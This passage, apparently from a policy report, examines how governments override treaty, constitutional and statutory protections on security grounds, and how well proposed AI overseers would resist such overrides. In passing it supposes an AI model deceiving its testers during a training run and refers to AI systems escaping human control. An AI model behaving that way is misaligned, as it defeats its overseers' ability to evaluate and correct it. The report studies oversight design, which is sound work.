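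The argument therefore depends more on the individual cases than on the statistics. The cases suggest that a statute can work well for a long time where courts are strong, as it did for the FTC for 90 years. But in the United States, an ordinary statute can no longer stop the president from firing the head of an AI overseer with power to stop a release, unless the Constitution or the Supreme Court's reading of it changes.

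## How do treaties and constitutions give way when governments invoke security?

A government can escape a treaty or a constitutional rule without amending it. It may be able to leave the treaty, suspend the rule during an emergency, or argue that the rule never covered security. In the United States, Congress can also override a treaty by passing an ordinary law. Drafters wrote many of these exits into the texts because few governments will sign a promise that might stop them from defending their country.

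### Withdrawal in the name of "supreme interests"

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles. The two sides hoped this would slow the race to build more missiles. The treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either side leave on six months' notice "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The side leaving had to say what the events were.

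The words "if it decides" left the judgement to the state that wanted to withdraw. The treaty set up a joint commission where the two sides could discuss complaints, but no court that could reject a state's reason for withdrawing.

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes Bush's complaint that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and rogue states. Because these threats came from outside the treaty, Russia could not have saved it by complying.

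The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and had the same exit clause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, the State Department had accused Russia since 2014 of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. In October 2018 President Trump said he would end the treaty, and on 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice. The White House announced that the United States would suspend its obligations the same day, so the treaty's limits did not stay in force for the United States during the notice period.

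Similar withdrawal clauses have rarely been used elsewhere. Finke found that no state had used the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, and that only North Korea had used the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many of that treaty's 190 parties do not recognise North Korea's departure. A treaty can therefore last even if it is easy to leave. Governments tend to leave when they badly want something that the treaty forbids, and few have openly wanted biological weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reuses the "supreme interests" wording but would require 12 months' notice.

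### The landmine convention

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or disturbs them. Under the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, a state can leave without showing that anything extraordinary has happened. It must send the other parties and the UN Security Council a full explanation of its reasons, and its exit takes effect six months later. But if it is in an armed conflict at that point, it stays bound until the conflict ends. States also cannot attach reservations, so a country cannot remain a party and exempt its border with Russia.

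On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that their countries intended to leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They argued that security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Poland, Baltics to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*. They wanted to give their armed forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to Calibre Defence's *Poland and Baltic states to leave Ottawa Treaty*. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April.

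All five states had joined the Mine Ban Treaty after 2002. Russia never joined, as ICDS's *Legality and Reality* (2026) points out, so its neighbours had given up a weapon that Russia could still use on their territory. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) objected that leaving put civilians at risk unnecessarily. Mines can kill long after a war ends, and they mainly endanger the people who live where soldiers laid them. No court had to choose between these arguments, because the five states could leave by giving their reasons and waiting.

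| Treaty | Leaving state | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | United States | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| INF Treaty | United States | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| Ottawa Convention | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Ottawa Convention | Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Ottawa Convention | Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
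| EU treaties | United Kingdom | 29 March 2017 | 31 January 2020 |

The countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty were the largest group to leave any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). The treaty had 166 parties before they left. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making mines.

Ukraine had no such option, because it was already at war. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the convention, which contains no procedure for suspension. The other parties rejected this at their meeting in December. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine’s suspension not allowed under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* praised them for establishing that a state cannot pause the treaty whenever convenient. But the convention relies on consultation and fact-finding missions, and no court could order Ukraine to comply.

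The wartime rule may also have encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave early. If Estonia had stayed in and Russia had attacked, Estonia would have been bound by the convention for the whole war. If a rule can be dropped only in peacetime, a government that thinks it might need to break it in an emergency has good reason to drop it beforehand.

### Could a state leave the euro for security reasons?

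Article 50 TEU lets any member state leave the EU without giving a reason. The state notifies the European Council and negotiates the terms. Its membership ends when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, failing that, two years after the notice, unless all the governments agree to extend that deadline. Britain needed three extensions and left 34 months after giving notice, even though it had kept its own currency.

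Since the treaties offer no way to give up the euro while staying in the EU, a government that wanted to take control of its national central bank would have to leave the EU, persuade every other member state to change the treaties, or break the law.

General treaty law would probably not help a government either. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parts of which Finke reproduces, lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent, and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. War does not transform the duty to leave the central bank alone, however inconvenient that duty becomes, so a government probably could not leave by arguing that it had joined the euro in peacetime. The Court of Justice could also rule on that argument,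 unlike the joint commission under the ABM Treaty.

Finland uses the euro and has left the Ottawa Convention, so it allows a fairly direct comparison. Leaving the convention drew some criticism and let Finland have anti-personnel mines again. If it left the EU to make its central bank pay for its army, it would lose its currency, its place in the single market and its claim to help under the EU's mutual defence clause. Fear of Russia led Finland to leave the convention, but it is also a reason to stay in the EU. An independent body is therefore safer when the treaty that protects it also provides things governments need when they feel threatened.

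### Suspending rights in an emergency

A state can sometimes stay in a treaty but suspend part of it for a while, which lawyers call derogation. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows this "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and must inform the Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the convention. A state may never derogate from some rules, such as the ban on torture. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU's Court of Justice, can review what the state does.

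After September 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty so that it could hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but ruled against the detentions. The government had left British suspects free, so it was hard to believe that the threat required detention. The Strasbourg court agreed in 2009, in A and Others v United Kingdom. Both courts largely trusted the government's view that an emergency existed but examined its response much more closely.

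Turkey derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights after the failed coup of July 2016. Police arrested the journalist Mehmet Altan that September, and in January 2018 Turkey's constitutional court held that his detention violated his rights. The criminal courts in Istanbul refused to release him. In March the European Court of Human Rights also ruled in his favor, finding that the emergency could not justify detaining him, but he remained in prison until June.

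The EU treaties contain no equivalent of Article 15 for the ECB, and Article 122 TFEU, which the EU used to freeze Russian assets, cannot serve as one.

### How governments use emergency clauses

Nine out of ten national constitutions have emergency clauses, which set out who can declare an emergency, on what grounds, and what the government may then do. In *State of Emergency*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt count at least 137 countries that declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency.

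They leave statutes out of their study because a legislature can change a statute quickly, "not least when a real or potential emergency arises", so they don't think it truly binds a government. They consider it an open question whether constitutional rules work as intended, and their findings are mixed.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that constitutional wording influences when governments declare emergencies. Their results suggest that it constrains even governments that came to power in a coup. But wording can also make declaring an emergency attractive. *This time is different?*, a study of the first wave of the pandemic, found that the main factor in whether a government declared an emergency was how much extra power it would gain, and that the severity of the epidemic made no difference. *State of Emergency* found that life also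 takes longer to return to normal after an emergency in countries where the emergency clause gives the government more power.

Some governments break even these permissive rules. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations, or 13%, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency improperly, exceeded its emergency powers, or continued past the time limit. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies over political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those over natural disasters. Security emergencies resemble political turmoil more than natural disasters, so they may also be more prone to abuse.

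They also found, oddly, that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. One explanation is that each extra requirement gives a hurried government another rule to break, much as Ukraine broke the Ottawa Convention because it could not lawfully leave.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely in democracies than under other regimes, the reverse of the usual pattern. The risk was also higher in countries with a better rule of law. Perhaps governments in such countries had stricter limits to exceed, or believed that voters would forgive them. These findings are correlations, and they depend on a judgment about which emergencies were unlawful. Still, they make it hard to assume that a well-run democracy will keep to its constitution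 when people are frightened.

Germany's Basic Law treats emergencies more narrowly. *Permanent Emergency* explains that the Basic Law has four separate kinds of emergency, each with its own conditions and each requiring the legislature's approval, and no catch-all clause. The power to end an emergency rests mainly with the Bundestag. A constitution gives an independent body much less protection if it lets a president rule by decree in a crisis.

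A state of emergency can also threaten a central bank's independence less directly. In Turkey, it helped President Erdoğan gain permanent powers over the bank, so he did not need emergency ones. After the 2016 coup attempt, he used the state of emergency to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees. It was still in force in April 2017, when he won the referendum that led to his power to dismiss central bank governors.

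### When security falls outside the treaty

Governments can also draft a treaty to exclude security matters. Under Article 4(2) TEU, national security is "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Two articles of the TFEU add narrower exceptions.

Article 346 lets a state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The state may also take the measures it "considers necessary" to protect those interests in connection with producing or trading arms. A court interprets this wording, although it sounds as broad as the ABM Treaty's "if it decides". Spain cited the arms exception to exempt arms purchases from value added tax. In Commission v Spain (C-414/97), the Court of Justice ruled in 1999 that Spain had not shown why its security required the exemption. Most of the tax would have gone back to the Spanish treasury, so paying it would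 hardly have weakened the army.

Article 347 concerns exceptional measures that a state may have to take in the event of war, serious internal disturbances or international tension that amounts to a threat of war. It obliges the states to consult each other so that these measures do not disrupt the EU's internal market. Under Article 348, the Commission or another state can go straight to the Court of Justice if it thinks a government is abusing these powers, and the Court then rules in secret.

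Greece relied on Article 347's predecessor in 1994 to justify closing its border to most trade with what is now North Macedonia. It said the dispute over its neighbour's name could lead to war. The Commission sued (C-120/94), and the Court refused to suspend the embargo while it considered the case. Greece lifted the embargo in 1995 and the Commission dropped the suit, so the Court never decided how far a government's own fear of war can justify such a measure.

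This uncertainty affects the ECB because a government under attack could argue that Article 347 lets it give orders to its national central bank, despite Article 130. No judgment rules out this argument, but it is weak. Such an order would interfere with a monetary policy shared with 20 other countries, and Article 347 is meant to limit the damage that national measures do to other countries.

### What security claims did to data protection authorities

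Article 16 TFEU also requires data protection authorities to be independent, as IT World Canada's *EU takes tough stance on data protection* notes. Every member state has such an authority, which enforces the rules on how companies and public bodies handle personal information. A 1995 EU directive required governments to give these authorities "complete independence". They supervise governments as well as companies, so they resemble an AI overseer more closely than a central bank does.

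German states put the data protection authorities that supervised private companies under government scrutiny. Germany argued that officials were only checking whether the authorities acted lawfully. In Commission v Germany (C-518/07), the Court of Justice ruled in March 2010 that authorities under such scrutiny were not completely independent. The EDPS (2010), the EU's own data protection supervisor, summarised the court's reasoning as requiring an authority to be free from direct and indirect influence and to stand outside the government, which may itself have an interest in the case. A ministry might, for example, want a company's data for the police.

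Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner in 2008 for six years. He carried out prominent investigations into the government's use of data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. In 2011 parliament passed a law abolishing his office at the end of the year, and a new agency replaced it under the country's new constitution. Jóri lost his job two years and nine months early. SCL's *Data Protection Independence for Supervisors* lists the grounds on which Hungarian law allowed his dismissal, including a criminal conviction and a conflict of interest, and none of them had arisen.

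The Court of Justice ruled against Hungary on 8 April 2014 in Commission v Hungary (C-288/12). A state may reorganise its data protection authority, but it must let the authority's head finish the term. Otherwise, the head might start doing what the government wants for fear of being removed through a reform. Peers (2014) compares the ruling with an earlier one against Austria, whose authority was formally part of the civil service and might therefore look partial.

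Hungary lost in court but still got most of what it wanted. The judgment came more than two years after Jóri left and less than six months before his term would have ended. Unlike the ruling on Latvia's central bank governor, it declared a breach without annulling the removal. The remedies differed because data protection commissioners have no equivalent of Article 14.2 of the ESCB Statute, even though the treaties protect the independence of both offices.

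Unlike Germany and Hungary, Britain based its defence on national security in Privacy International (C-623/17), a case brought by the campaign group of that name. British law let ministers order telecoms companies to hand over data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Britain and several other governments argued that Article 4(2) TEU put these orders outside EU law.

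The Court of Justice disagreed in October 2020, when Britain had left the EU but still applied EU law. It held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The British law imposed duties on companies that EU data rules already covered, so those rules applied, and they did not allow indiscriminate transfers of this kind.

The judges did give governments more power when national security was at stake. In La Quadrature du Net, decided the same day, they let governments order companies to store everyone's data for a limited time if the country faces a serious threat that is real and either present or foreseeable. But a court or an independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision.

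Article 4(2) has more force when a state acts without using companies. If an intelligence agency taps a network itself, the Court leaves the matter to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* calls this boundary unclear and gives the example of Pegasus, spyware that governments buy and install on people's phones.

The guarantee of independence has the same limit. Article 16 covers what member states do within the scope of EU law, so a data protection authority may be independent but have no EU-law power over the intelligence service. The ECB is less exposed to this because monetary policy for the euro area belongs exclusively to the EU. A government may be able to avoid a supervisor of security agencies without threatening or dismissing anyone if it can move the activity outside the supervisor's jurisdiction.

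### How the United States leaves its treaties

In American courts, a treaty is no harder to override than an ordinary law. The Constitution ranks treaties and federal statutes equally, and if they conflict, judges apply the later one. Other countries can still complain that the United States has broken the treaty, but that does not help someone who relies on it in an American court.

Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer, had lived in San Francisco for 12 years when he visited China in 1887 with a certificate entitling him to return. Treaties with China also protected his right to come back. While he was sailing back in October 1888, Congress passed a law cancelling all such certificates, and officials refused to let him land. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1889, although it accepted that the law contradicted the treaties. Justice Field wrote that a nation's highest duty is to preserve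 its independence and protect itself against foreign aggression and encroachment. He said that immigration could be such a threat, and that the courts could not question the political branches' judgement of the danger.

The US president can often withdraw from a treaty without Congress. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but does not mention how to end one. The Congressional Research Service notes that under the INF Treaty, the president could decide that the country's supreme interests were in danger and give notice of withdrawal without seeking Congress's approval or consulting it.

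Members of Congress have sued presidents for withdrawing from treaties without congressional approval, and failed. When President Carter moved to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power to do so, and four justices thought courts should stay out of such disputes. In 2002, a federal court dismissed a suit by 32 House members over President Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

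Congress has passed laws to restrain presidents from withdrawing from treaties. A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory. The administration considered the requirement unconstitutional and gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the United States left that November. In 2023 Congress passed a stronger law that forbids the president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the support of two-thirds of the Senate. If a president ignored it, anyone challenging the withdrawal would first have to persuade a court to hear the case.

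## What AI overseers exist or are proposed, and who can override them?

No existing or proposed AI overseer has protection comparable to Article 130. Most are offices inside a government department. The few designs that would stop a single government from dismissing the overseer's leaders still let governments veto its decisions.

Many countries have no dedicated AI regulator. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no developer of the most capable models but still influence how people use them. The sample includes the EU but not the United States or China. Of the 144 governance bodies in the study, only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and four in five have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI models can act on what they find. Outside the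 EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

A data protection authority that takes on AI may keep the independence it has under its older mandate, which can be an advantage. But these authorities mostly regulate the companies that use AI and have little power over those that build it.

### The European Union's AI Office and national authorities

The EU's AI Act of 2024, an ordinary EU regulation, gives the European Commission the power to supervise general-purpose AI models. The Commission does this through its AI Office, which it set up by its own decision in January 2024. It appoints the Office's head and can reassign them. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

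Being part of the Commission gives the AI Office some protection. Commissioners have a treaty guarantee much like Article 130, so a French minister cannot lawfully order the Commission to drop a case against a French AI company. But nothing comparable protects the Office from the commissioners, who also promote Europe's AI industry and negotiate trade with Washington. Lawmakers could also take away the Office's powers by amending the AI Act.

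National authorities supervise most other AI systems and can order dangerous ones off the market. Article 70 of the Act requires them to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. It doesn't set a term of office for their heads or limit the grounds for dismissing them, so each country decides both. This requirement is weaker than the "complete independence" that EU law requires of data protection authorities.

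Under the AI Act, member states must assign supervision of high-risk AI in policing, border control and the courts to a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence. These are probably the best protected AI overseers in Europe. Article 16 TFEU protects data protection authorities when they enforce data protection rules, but it is less clear that it protects their work under the AI Act.

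Article 2(3) of the Act leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion somewhat, because a company that sells the same system to an army and a hospital must still follow the Act for the hospital. But a government can avoid the overseer by ordering a separate version for its army. Governments don't need the argument that failed for Britain in the Privacy International case, because lawmakers wrote the security exclusion into the Act.

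The Act also has an override for civilian uses. For exceptional reasons of public security, a national authority may let someone use a high-risk system before it has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. In urgent cases, the police may start using the system and ask for permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it and discard the results.

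The 2026 Digital Omnibus showed how quickly lawmakers can change the AI Act. The Commission proposed this package of amendments in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. This took about eight months, while adding the two sentences of Article 136(3) to the TFEU took two and a half years. The Omnibus also strengthened the Act by banning apps that generate fake nude images. Lawmakers could rewrite Article 70 by the same procedure, without the consent of every member state.

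### How the US government stopped two models

On 12 June 2026, the US government made a company withdraw an AI model for the first time, although the country had no AI regulator with the power to block one. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including the newly released Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and that informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

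Export controls normally rest on a 2018 statute that exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies in court. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time. So the government could stop a model within days without the agreement of any independent body, and nobody outside the government could easily have overruled it.

This security-driven override is unusual because the government intervened to stop a model, not to release one. People who worry about dangerous AI may welcome that. But a government that can halt a model by its own decision can also allow its release the same way, and a company may get its model back by bargaining instead of passing a test.

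A presidential order that June also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders could not easily tell what companies had to do to satisfy it.

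The White House's AI task force, the "SI Force", has since told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, three serious bills on the most advanced AI were before Congress, and none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

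| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | A developer needs approval first | Models must meet federal safety standards |

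Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require them to keep humans in charge. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. The act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

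Drafts in Congress have differed on who the overseer should be. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. ArcaMax reported that a June draft would have written CAISI into law but ended its authority after three years. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dropped CAISI, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. It gives the rulemaking power to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as still in committee in September.

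Both the July FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to stop a model in an emergency. According to BillTrack50, the July version of the FRONTIER Act covers models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

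If the SAFE AI Act passes, the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that government evaluators find gives dangerous help with biological weapons. If the Pentagon wanted the model anyway, the president could tell the secretary to lift the block, and could immediately fire a secretary who refused. The president would not need a security exception in the law, or even the ruling in Trump v. Slaughter, because presidents could already fire cabinet secretaries at will. The evaluators could object, but they would work for the same secretary.

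The secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary could stop a model without the mandatory tests that are supposed to inform such a decision.

State regulators would be harder for the president to control, because a president cannot fire a California or New York official. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. But Congress can override state law with an ordinary statute, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done so for some AI safety rules.

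### A private regulator with public supervision

Another American proposal would put AI oversight in a private body to try to avoid the president's power to fire officials. The proposal copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an organisation of securities firms that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

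Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version on 14 July 2026. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes Google's version, in which companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.

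Thomas gives the most detailed account of how an AI overseer could stay independent. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent members would outnumber those from industry by two or three, and a new independent member would need majority support from both groups. A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the body, so Congress could not cut off its money by refusing an annual budget. On paper, this resembles the ECB's Executive Board, which also has long terms and separate funding.

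The resemblance does not extend to the body's decisions, which a government agency could overturn. Under American constitutional doctrine, a private organisation's rules can bind companies only if a government agency approves them. In Thomas's design, the supervising agency would also approve the body's budget, hear appeals and have the power to veto board candidates. A developer that failed a safety test could appeal first to the board and then to the agency, whose head the president can fire. If the president wanted the model released, the agency could decide the appeal in the developer's favour. Thomas would require the agency to give reasons for its rules and let courts settle disputes, which would make such interference more visible and somewhat riskier.

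Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, doubts that the private body would keep even this much freedom. Congress gave stock exchanges wide powers to govern themselves in 1934, but an SEC chairman said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door", and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the exchanges' rules. A body that can stop a company from selling its main product also needs closer government supervision, for constitutional reasons, than one that publishes technical advice. Frazier would therefore split the testing among several specialised private bodies and leave the power to block a release with federal agencies. That makes sense constitutionally, but it gives the decision that most needs protection back to officials the president controls.

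The government could also take control of oversight on security grounds less visibly, by classifying test results. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas tests of advanced AI soon would. If a test shows that a model can find flaws in the power grid's software, the government may classify that result at once and decide who learns of it. The overseer might then be unable to explain publicly why it blocked the model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which results stay public, which go only to the developer and which become secret, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has set limits.

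### What exists between countries

The closest thing to an international guarantee of independent AI oversight is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024. It requires each party to have independent bodies that oversee compliance with its rules on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. It has no court of its own, and a party can leave a few months after giving notice.

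On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader political agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far these are only aims, with no terms on who would do the checking, whether the compact would bind anyone or how a country could leave.

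The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has written a complete draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models in 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

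A Coalition Technical Body would monitor these runs and could pause one that showed worrying capabilities. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would appoint the technical body's director-general for four years, renewable once, and could recall them at any time. The Council would decide by consensus, so neither country could remove the director-general alone. But each Council member could veto any of the technical body's decisions.

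If the technical body paused an American training run because the model had begun to deceive its testers, the United States could veto the pause without showing that security required the veto. China could complain, but the Executive Council settles disputes, and the United States could presumably withhold its consent there to a ruling against itself. Governments have no such veto over the ECB, whose disputes go to judges.

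The draft's two leading members could also change it easily, because amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, even if every other party objects. The draft argues that requiring consensus guards against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. That is true if only one of the two governments feels the pressure, but if both decide they need more powerful AI, they can weaken the rules together.

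MIRI's researchers have also published a version with more members and a stronger amendment rule, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its 15-member council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats. Most decisions need only a majority, so no single government can veto the agency's daily work. Amendments to the main text need every party's acceptance, although silence for 90 days counts as acceptance if the council recommends the change. This proposal comes closest of these to the ECB's entrenchment, but the council can recall the agency's head by a two-thirds vote, and no independent court protects the agency.

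### How a country could leave an AI treaty

Both drafts copy the "supreme interests" exit clause of arms control treaties but add duties during the 12-month notice period. Article XV requires the departing country to hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After it leaves, other countries may still use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force to stop it from building superintelligence.

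This would impose a heavy penalty for leaving, but unlike with the euro, other countries would have to enforce it. A government that leaves because it urgently wants more powerful AI has little reason to give up its chips first. A small country might comply under threat, but threatening the United States or China would risk war between nuclear powers. The exit condition is therefore weakest against the two countries that matter most.

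MIRI acknowledges that withdrawal is hard to prevent and mentions stronger options. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or fit new chips with locks that disable them unless several countries keep renewing their approval. A country could then withdraw but could not keep its chips working. This would give the agreement something like the ECB's control over its own money, provided that no government found a way round the locks.

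Finke worries instead that a country outside the agreement might catch up while its members are still bound. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. That would let members respond before a rival finished building. MIRI's notice period has nearly the opposite purpose, which is to give the other members time to make sure the departing country can't build dangerous AI.

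Finke also proposes that the agreement expire after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, such as progress on preventing AI systems from escaping human control. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The expiry date might persuade a hesitant government to sign, but it would give an overseer far less protection than a guarantee that lasts until every member agrees to remove it.

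If every country able to build frontier AI had joined, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no provision on withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The EU treaties themselves had no exit clause until 2009. Without the clause, a government would have no easy legal way out, but it could still break the agreement if there were no court or control over the chips.

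## Would a treaty or constitution protect an AI overseer better than a statute?

A treaty would probably protect an AI overseer better than a statute against a single government that obeys the law. It would help much less against a government that leaves the treaty, or defies it by restarting computers the overseer has shut down. A constitution's protection would usually fall between that of a statute and a treaty. These are inferences from central banks, data protection authorities and arms control. No treaty or constitution yet protects an AI overseer that has any power to stop AI systems, so no government has tried to override an overseer with that protection.

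### Seven ways to override an overseer

A government can attack an overseer's legal basis, leaders, money or jurisdiction, or ignore the overseer. The table gives one case for each method and each kind of legal text. Some cases are only analogies because they concern other kinds of bodies.

| Route | Ordinary statute | Constitution | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal or amendment | EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in about eight months | Erdoğan's side rewrote much of Turkey's constitution by referendum in 2017 | A short change to the TFEU that every state supported took two and a half years |
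| Dismissal | President Trump fired an FTC commissioner despite for-cause protection | Hungary replaced its data protection office under a new constitution, and the head lost the job | The Court of Justice put Latvia's governor back in office, after a year |
| Loss of funds | Romanian law takes 80% of the central bank's net revenue every month | Germany's Basic Law keeps essential spending decisions with parliament | The Court of Justice ruled against a Slovenian scheme that would have drained the central bank's reserves |
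| Bypass through another legal power | The US Commerce Department stopped two AI models with export controls | Decrees under Turkey's new presidency let the president dismiss the central bank governor | EU governments used Article 122 to avoid Hungary's veto over sanctions |
| Security exclusion | The AI Act exempts purely military and national security systems | The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief | The Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence |
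| Emergency or exit | Britain's Treasury may direct the Bank of England for up to three months | Governments broke the rules in 13% of the emergencies in one large study | Five states left the Ottawa Convention on six months' notice |
| Open defiance | A US administration ignored a law requiring 120 days' warning before it gave notice under the Open Skies Treaty | Istanbul courts kept a journalist in prison after Turkey's constitutional court ruled for him | Ukraine suspended the Ottawa Convention, which has no procedure for that |

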